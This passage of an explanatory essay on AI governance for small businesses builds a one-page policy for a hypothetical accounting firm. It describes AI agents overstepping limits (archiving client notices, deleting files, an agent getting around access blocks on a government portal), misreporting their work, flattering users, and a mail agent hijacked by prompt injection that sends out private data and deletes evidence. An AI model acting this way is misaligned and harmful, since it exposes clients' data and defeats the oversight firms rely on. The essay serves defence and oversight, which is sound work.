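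Even if every firm took part, the regulator's total would not include some failures, however often they happened. The accounting firm has no duty to notify the OAIC when its agent archives a tax authority's notice, or when a partner loses clients after following a chatbot's flattering advice on fees.

When model misbehavior does reach the statistics, it may be recorded as a data leak. Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* recounts that in June 2026 an OpenAI research agent got around access blocks on a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told the government in September. Human Resources Director's headline, *AI data breach exposes gaps in Australia's government cyber defences* (2026), correctly calls this a data breach, but the agent was also doing something its developer had not asked for. Likewise, the incident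 in which the supplier's email tricked the mailbox agent would be recorded as a leaked tax return.

Academic research has the same emphasis. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) reviews 24 studies relevant to employees' use of personal AI accounts at work. Of these, 58% examined data exposure in some depth and 38% examined false or unreliable output. Bello and Hastings warn that the percentages show what researchers study, not what happens most often. The same warning applies to a list of risks in a consultant's template.

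### What privacy law requires

The second premise is sound. *Data security*, an Australian government web page on AI, explains that businesses using personal information in or from an AI system must comply with the country's privacy principles, even if another company supplied the system. *Data breach response*, by the IT firm Codehyper, cites penalties of up to A$50 million for serious or repeated privacy breaches.

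Small firms rarely face anything like that. In Britain, 1% of the businesses that noticed a breach or attack reported fines or related legal costs. In Australia, a twelve-person accounting firm might fall below the turnover threshold for the small-business exemption, though All IT Services warns that the exemption has more exceptions than most owners realize. For accountants, having to tell a client that a stranger has their tax return may be a stronger deterrent than the maximum fine.

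But privacy duties apply even when no employee made the mistake, so privacy law is a poor reason to ignore model misbehavior. If the mailbox agent sends the builder's tax return to a criminal, the builder's privacy suffers just as much as if a bookkeeper had sent it. According to the government page, the privacy principles also cover personal details that an AI system infers or makes up, even if they are wrong. So a firm that takes its privacy duties seriously has reason to care about both prompt injection and invented facts.

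The argument is weaker for the other failures. A model can archive an unanswered notice or agree to a doubtful tax deduction without breaching anyone's privacy, although the firm could still be liable to the client for the result.

### Are the remedies cheap, and do they work?

The best argument for focusing on data leakage is probably that many small firms have not finished basic security work. According to the DSIT and Home Office survey, 47% of British businesses require a second login step for at least some of their systems, 51% have rules for storing and moving personal data securely, and only 19% gave staff any cyber security training or awareness sessions in the past year. If a firm has no second login step and its office manager has one free afternoon, the manager should set one up before reading about specification gaming.

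Employers' AI rules mostly concern data too. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Just over half said their organization had no policy on generative AI, or none they knew of. The other 103 picked the rules that applied to them from a list:

| Employer's rule | People reporting it | Share of the 103 |
|---|---|---|
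| Remove identifying details from what staff enter | 47 | 46% |
| Never enter personal information | 43 | 42% |
| Use only documents up to a set level of confidentiality | 41 | 40% |
| Limit sharing or outside use of ChatGPT's output | 36 | 35% |
| Only certain departments or people may use it | 33 | 32% |
| Training required first | 12 | 12% |
| Other restrictions | 13 | 13% |

The top three rules all govern what goes into the tool. The fourth limits where the output may go but doesn't require anyone to check it. This looks a lot like the small-business frameworks. However, the researchers were studying privacy and wrote the list themselves, so a rule on checking facts or supervising agents could appear only under "other". The answers also date from around early 2024, when few offices had agents.

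Rules like these are easy to write, but they may not change much. People whose employers had policies knew slightly more about how ChatGPT handles data, but on average they judged fewer than 40% of the study's true-or-false statements correctly. Ninety percent of all participants wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymize their personal information.

In the worldwide University of Melbourne and KPMG results, employees were more likely to have uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools if their employer had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%) than if it had no policy (33%). This suggests that a written rule often fails to stop the behavior it forbids. It doesn't show that policies cause leaks, because organizations that use AI heavily or have already had an incident are probably more likely to write rules.

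Nirschl and colleagues argued that blocking ChatGPT is ineffective because staff can switch to less well-vetted tools. They recommended practical training alongside restrictions. Such training costs a small firm more than a template, so the third premise is more accurate about the rules than about getting people to follow them.

### Few agents, for now

Dynamic Business reported in November 2026 that almost no small Australian businesses were using agents yet, which fits most broader adoption surveys. For a firm that uses only a chatbot, unrequested actions are a minor concern and prompt injection can do much less damage, so a consultant writing for such firms could reasonably cover both topics briefly.

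None of the frameworks covers sycophancy, and the premise doesn't justify leaving it out, because sycophancy can occur with just a chatbot. If frameworks matched their contents to the tools that small firms actually use, more of them would cover sycophancy than prompt injection.

The premise may also stop being true without the owner deciding anything. Suppose the accounting firm had never bought its mailbox agent, but an update to its practice-management software added an assistant that emails clients about missing documents and closes their files when they don't reply. The software has been on the firm's list of approved tools for years, so nobody requests or reviews the assistant, and the partners would still say on a survey that they don't use agents.

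The National AI Centre's advice to register AI built into other products covers existing software that gains the power to act without approval, but it doesn't show how common this is. Nobody appears to have counted the small firms affected. Vendors may also leave a new feature switched off until a customer asks for it, or have it prepare drafts for a person to send.

The Pax8 survey provides a little indirect evidence. In the survey, 52% of AI-engaged businesses were developing automated workflows that connect AI to other systems. These businesses chose to develop them and are keener on AI than most. Still, an automated workflow can have much the same powers as an agent, even if its owner doesn't call it one.

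Few firms seem ready for the change. In the British survey, 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of those had any cyber security practices for managing its risks. It would therefore be risky for an author to leave out agents and assume that owners will look for new advice when they get one, especially since some owners won't know they have one.

### Does a short policy have to be about data?

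Employees do overlook policies. In the worldwide survey, 19% didn't know whether their employer had a policy on generative AI, and 56% of those who used AI at work had done so without knowing whether it was allowed. A longer document would hardly help them, and it wouldn't suit the person who has to maintain it. The British survey aimed to interview whoever was most responsible for cyber security, and in small businesses that was most often a general office manager (26%).

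None of this tests the claim, which would require giving some firms a short policy and others a long one and comparing what their staff did. Nirschl and colleagues came closest. They found that people whose employers had a policy used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, but that the type of rule made little difference, and they suggested that having a policy at all may matter more than what it contains. That helps the case for short policies, although the study measured how people used ChatGPT, not whether they leaked data.

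It also weakens the claim that data rules need all the space. The fifth premise limits how many rules a policy can have but doesn't determine which ones. TC Computer Consulting's two pages include a section on telling clients when AI contributed to the work. A sentence on which actions an agent may take without approval would fit in the same space and prevent more harm at the accounting firm.

A defender of the focus on data leakage might reply that copyright lawyers, bias researchers and accessibility advocates could each ask for one more sentence too, and the policy would soon be ten pages long. This is a fair point, so an author has to rank the risks for a particular kind of firm. But a ranking based on breach notifications will put leaks first partly because the law requires firms to count them.

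### Do authors write about the risks they can sell against?

A less charitable explanation is that authors describe the risks their own products address. Compuloop's *Early 2026 Australian Cyber Attacks* (2026) uses recent attacks to argue for secure logins, software updates, backups and email security, on a website that sells IT support packages. Appalach AI's *81% of Small Businesses Were Breached Last Year* follows breach statistics with an invitation to talk to the company's consultants. Data Centre Solutions' *Cyber security climbs the SMB agenda as AI pressure exposes resilience gaps* reports that 81% of small and medium-sized businesses are unprepared, or only starting to prepare, for AI-related threats, then describes how the software company Sage builds security into its products.

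Insurers have a similar interest. *Data breaches hit record scale as cyber cover gap persists* (Sanjose, 2026) presents Australia's breach figures to insurance brokers as evidence of a gap in cover.

Some sales pitches also exaggerate. Codehyper claims that 60% of small businesses that suffer a serious breach close within six months. Serious breaches are only a fraction of all incidents, so the British figures don't directly disprove this. But 72% of the affected British businesses said their most disruptive incident took no time at all to recover from, which makes the 60% figure hard to believe without good evidence.

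These examples show that companies link risks to their services, but not that the link caused the omissions, and some evidence suggests it didn't. The National Cybersecurity Alliance is a nonprofit, yet three of the four common risks it lists involve misplaced information. The checklist in the Australian government's small-business guide has a similar emphasis. University researchers with no product to sell have also studied data exposure more than other problems. Sista AI sells agents but also warns about them, and Jones IT, an IT provider, tells readers that security practices aren't enough.

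Expertise may explain the pattern better than greed does. In the British survey, 64% of small businesses had an outside cyber security provider. When businesses of all sizes looked for cyber security advice, 27% turned to outside consultants or IT providers, while 1% named the National Cyber Security Centre. If the IT provider also writes the AI policy, it could produce the same two pages whether it was sticking to what it knows or trying to make money.

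Customers and insurers reinforce the habit. Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate, requires firewalls, secure settings, user access controls, malware protection and software updates. One small technology business told the survey's interviewers it was looking into the certificate "purely because clients are asking for it". A charity said insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without it. The share of small businesses holding the certificate rose from 5% to 12% in a year, and 55% had some form of cyber insurance.

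These pressures are stronger evidence than a sales link because they give a firm a financial reason to work on access control, no matter who wrote its policy. It is less clear whether insurers and customers have begun asking small firms about AI agents. If they ask only about the five areas, the accounting firm could satisfy them without anyone checking what its mailbox agent is allowed to send.

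## Which existing controls catch these failures, and what should be added?

An IT provider could defend a two-page policy by arguing that its general controls catch model misbehavior without naming it. For example, a person who checks every reply before it goes out might stop a hijacked agent without having heard of prompt injection.

The table rates six common controls against the three failures that small-business frameworks often omit. The ratings are judgments, not measurements, of how well each control would catch each failure if the accounting firm applied it the way a typical template describes.

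| Control | Unrequested actions | Prompt injection | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-tool list | No. The agent is on the list. | A little. The list keeps out unknown agents, but an approved one still reads strangers' email. | No. An approved chatbot can flatter too. |
| Never-paste list | No. It governs what staff enter, not what the agent does. | No. The attacker's text comes from outside, and the agent opens the file itself. | No. A question about fees need not include anything confidential. |
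| Least privilege | Partly. The agent can't damage what it can't reach, but it can misuse the access it needs. | Partly. Access to fewer files limits the theft but doesn't prevent the attack. | No. Flattering advice requires no special access. |
| Human review | Partly. A person has to see the action in advance and look at it properly. | Partly. An attentive person may notice a strange attachment. | Barely. The reviewer is usually the person the chatbot agreed with. |
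| Vendor checks | A little. The vendor can test the agent but not the firm's instructions to it. | Partly. The vendor can supply attack test results, but can't promise complete resistance. | A little. Security certificates don't measure flattery, and an update can change it. |
| Incident reporting | Late. Someone must first notice what the agent did. | Late. The firm may learn of it from the client. | Rarely. Nobody sees an incident. |

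Least privilege and human review can both limit the damage an agent does, but someone has to set them up with the agent in mind. An office manager who reads "least privilege" will probably think of staff accounts and check that the receptionist can't open the payroll. Until someone tells her about prompt injection, she has little reason to ask whether software that reads strangers' email should also be able to open client folders.

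The defense fails for sycophancy, since none of the six controls does much against it.

### How often do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Small-business frameworks rely heavily on human review. To test how well this works, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden mistake that passed the automatic checks. For example, a program that totaled a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

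Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had skipped the review. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required check, but it was often too general to help, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. Useful tests targeted a specific requirement, for instance by entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the total came to zero. At the accounting firm, looking up the tax deadline is a specific check, unlike rereading a draft for tone.

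Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If this applies to offices, an accountant should check a reply about tax, even if the receptionist uses the chatbot more.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably.

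Seeing the AI's answer can mislead a reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, including 76 it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers helped when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. People did not show the same bias when they answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers. An accountant might therefore do better to work out the deadline before reading the draft.

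### Approval by habit

People often review an agent's work by approving its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

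An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Human testers stopped only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. An owner approving a payment from the firm's bank account would probably be more careful. In October the company announced that the same kind of check would become the default in most Claude apps, so some small firms may now have this control without choosing it.

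In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a setting closer to office work. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

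| How people supervised the agent | People | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 34 | 60% |
| Decided only on actions that an AI model referred to them | 44 | 54% |
| Wrote standing rules in advance | 35 | 40% |

The AI model referred all seven unrequested actions to the people in its group, who still approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, because Yan counted an action as unrequested if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant liked the idea. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling.

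The standing rules covered spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. People could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A "never" rule blocked every action it covered. The comparison between groups is imperfect because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the group that wrote rules. Still, a firm whose policy requires the agent to ask first may get less protection than it expects.

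People who decided on each of the 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. If the accounting firm's mailbox agent wrote 60 replies a day, someone working at that speed would approve them all in eight minutes, without time to open the attachments. Spending a minute on each reply would take an hour a day, which might cancel much of the benefit of having the agent.

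Real incidents show the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request showed a technical command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

### Reviewing a hijacked agent

Review is harder still when an attacker has taken control of the agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. One of them, a mail agent, obeyed a malicious email, sent out private information and deleted the evidence.

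Among people who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder with every answer and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, so the small difference between the reminder and the alert may mean little. Before the tasks, about 76% of participants had said they often checked AI output.

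A policy sentence advising staff to use AI carefully is much like the general warning. Even the interrupting alert failed for three-quarters of the people who saw it, so an accounting firm shouldn't depend on someone noticing the supplier's trick.

One bad incident may not keep an office alert for long either. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without mistakes came in between. These numbers are very small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

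### Making review more useful

Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions can improve review. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its coding agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual actions. Users evidently read the plans, though they may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives to simple approval, such as reviewing an agent's plans, editing its proposed actions, flagging irreversible ones and redirecting it during a task. It also cites a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that attackers may deliberately tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

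The wording of an approval request matters too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that a request should make clear whether the user can undo the action. They also advised developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. A bookkeeper would learn much more from "Attach Harris 2025 tax return and send to an address we have never written to" than from "Send reply?"

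Feedback seems to help as well. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their work had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden mistakes, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better. An IT provider could try something similar by occasionally planting a wrong attachment in a draft, as some firms already do with fake phishing emails. Nobody seems to have tested this with office staff.

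### Why review is weakest against flattery

A reviewer can check a tax deadline on the tax authority's website, or notice that a tax return doesn't belong in a reply about stationery. But when a partner reviews a chatbot's advice on raising fees, the obvious comparison is with the partner's own opinion. A sycophantic answer passes because the chatbot has matched that opinion.

Flattery may also make the partner less inclined to check the advice. Cheng and colleagues found that people had more trust in both the competence and the integrity of sycophantic models. In the labeling experiment, people who thought well of AI corrected it less. If the same holds here, the partner may review the most slanted advice least carefully. No study cited here has tested that whole sequence.

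A second reviewer helps only if the firm keeps their judgment independent. If one partner shows the other a confident letter announcing a 15% fee rise, the letter could sway them both. It would be better to give the second partner the figures and the question, without the chatbot's answer or the first partner's preference. An owner who works alone would have to ask someone outside the business.

### What guides that address agents recommend

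The Cyber Readiness Institute's guide is the most specific of those that discuss agents for small firms. It recommends that each agent have its own login and only the access it needs, and that a person approve payments, deletions and emails to customers. It also explains indirect prompt injection, advises firms to ask vendors how they defend against it, and adds it to the incident plan.

Under that advice, the accounting firm's agent could no longer answer clients by itself. The firm would also need an IT provider for some of the ten steps, such as filtering the agent's output and setting alerts for unusual behavior. The guide's terminology is a little confusing because it uses "prompt injectors" for agents that write their own prompts. The guide doesn't mention sycophancy.

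The National AI Centre's *Foundations*, the shorter version of its *Guidance for AI adoption*, gives firms more freedom. It recommends automated monitoring when the stakes are low and mandatory human review when they are high, so the firm has to judge the stakes correctly. It also includes a way for affected people to report problems and a plan for keeping essential work going if the AI system fails, both useful ideas that the Cyber Readiness Institute leaves out.

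Dynamic Business simplified the Australian advice into a rule that someone must approve any step the firm could not easily reverse, including payments, deletions and customer messages. After the gym incident, ASD stressed human approval, especially when an agent's actions might involve outside services or other users. A person who followed that advice would have had a chance to stop the agent from removing a stranger from the waitlist.

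Georgetown's CSET recommends limiting the actions an agent can take and the data it can see, and suggests starting with a pilot and expanding in stages. CSET does not name prompt injection or sycophancy, but it advises firms never to treat AI as the only source of information for a decision, which would help against sycophancy. It also notes that leaders of small organizations can see more of the daily work and respond faster, and the office manager at a twelve-person firm might, for example, hear about a missing reply over lunch.

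*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Australian AI Safety Institute's first report, distinguishes three settings: one organization controls all the agents, several organizations share a set of rules, or agents interact in the open with no common authority. A single firm has fewer controls available as its agents deal with more outsiders. The report doesn't cover failures of individual agents, so it would offer little help to an owner worried about archived emails.

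It becomes more relevant once suppliers' agents start writing to the firm's agent. Solomon (2026) summarized the report for businesses in *When AI agents interact*. Solomon advised any firm whose agent connects to anonymous people or their agents to assume that someone might attack the agent, and to limit the agent's access inside the firm. Solomon also announced that the National AI Centre would publish new guidance on agents.

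All of these organizations favor limits on access and some human oversight. But the Cyber Readiness Institute, the National AI Centre and CSET do not warn small firms that people start approving requests out of habit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre raised the related problem that agents can act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

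### A one-page policy for the accounting firm

The accounting firm could shorten its existing rules and add six new ones without needing more than a page. The existing rules might become:

- Use only the AI tools on the firm's list, through a work account with two-step login.
- Enter client information only in tools that the list approves for it. Never enter passwords.
- Whoever sends AI-drafted work is responsible for it. Check dates, figures and legal claims against the original source.
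- Report mistakes the same day. Nobody will be punished for an honest one.

The new rules might be:

1. **Drafts only.** An agent that reads outside mail may write drafts. It may not send mail, open client folders, make payments or delete anything. The person who sends the reply attaches any documents.
2. **Sign-off.** Before any other AI tool does something hard to undo, such as making a payment, filing a return or changing bank details, a partner must see exactly what it will do and approve it.
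3. **Limits in the instructions.** Write down what the agent must not do. Tell it to stop when it can't finish and to list what remains.
4. **Check the mailbox itself.** Every day, the office manager looks through archived messages that received no reply, and does not rely on the agent's report.
5. **The case against.** Before asking AI about prices, staff or a doubtful tax position, write down your own view. Ask without revealing it, then ask for the strongest case against the plan. For a major decision, put the same question to another partner.
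6. **Odd behavior.** If an AI tool does something nobody asked for, or drops an answer when someone merely disagrees, save the conversation and tell the office manager that day. She may switch the tool off. Clients can report problems to her too.

The effort in the table below is a rough estimate for this firm.

| New rule | Failure addressed | Effort | Risk that remains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
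| Drafts only | Prompt injection and unrequested actions | An hour or two to set up, then up to an hour a day to send replies | A draft may quote another client's email, and the sender may miss it | Some evidence: approval alone often fails, while "never" rules held in a simulation |
| Sign-off | Unrequested actions and prompt injection | A few minutes a day if requests are rare | The partner may approve out of habit | Some evidence: people stopped 14% of dangerous commands in one experiment and 60% of unrequested actions in another |
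| Limits in the instructions | Unrequested actions | Half an hour, plus updates | Nobody foresees every problem, and models sometimes ignore limits | Evidence: models in simulated offices broke rules far less often when the user stated them |
| Check the mailbox | Unrequested actions and false reports | About ten minutes a day | A poor reply still counts as a reply | Evidence that agents misreport their work; the check itself rests on reasoning |
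| The case against | Sycophancy | Ten minutes per decision, more with a second partner | The chatbot may raise weak objections, or the partner may ignore good ones | Mostly reasoning, with indirect evidence |
| Odd behavior | All three | A few minutes per report | Nobody reports what nobody notices | Reasoning |

The IT provider should enforce the first two rules through the software's settings wherever possible. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Written instructions are useful, but removing an agent's permission to delete messages prevents deletion even if the agent doesn't follow the instructions.

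The first rule burdens the firm the most, because it makes the agent much less convenient. The firm could reduce this burden by letting ordinary software send a few fixed replies, such as a confirmation that a message has arrived. The agent would choose the reply but could not change its wording, add an attachment or pick the recipient. An attacker might then trigger the wrong reply with a malicious email, but could not use that reply to obtain a client's tax return.

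Rules about irreversible actions would not have prevented the archiving of the eleven emails, since anyone can move a message back to the inbox, but the firm could not undo the missed tax deadline. Anthropic's automated check has a similar gap because it mainly targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. The policy therefore also needs a check of the mailbox.

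A random sample would be a poor substitute. If the agent archives 500 messages in a week and the office manager opens 20 at random, she has only about a 36% chance of finding at least one of the eleven. A list of archived messages with no reply would include all eleven, along with newsletters and other messages that need no answer. Checking the list daily would also leave more time to respond before a deadline.

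The evidence for asking a chatbot to argue against a plan is indirect. Conlon and Schwardmann's instructions to their more sycophantic chatbot had an effect in all 30 tasks, which suggests that instructions can affect flattery. However, the researchers did not test whether asking for objections leads to better decisions.

A chatbot asked for objections will supply some even if the plan is excellent, so the partner shouldn't count them or treat their existence as a warning. It is more useful to ask whether any objection is new, whether the firm can check it, and whether it would change the decision.

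The firm does not have to adopt everything at once. If it had only the staff chatbot, it could leave out the first four new rules and keep the ones on the case against a plan and on odd behavior. Since it also has a mailbox agent that can open client folders and send email, it should start by removing those two abilities, even if that slows replies for a while.
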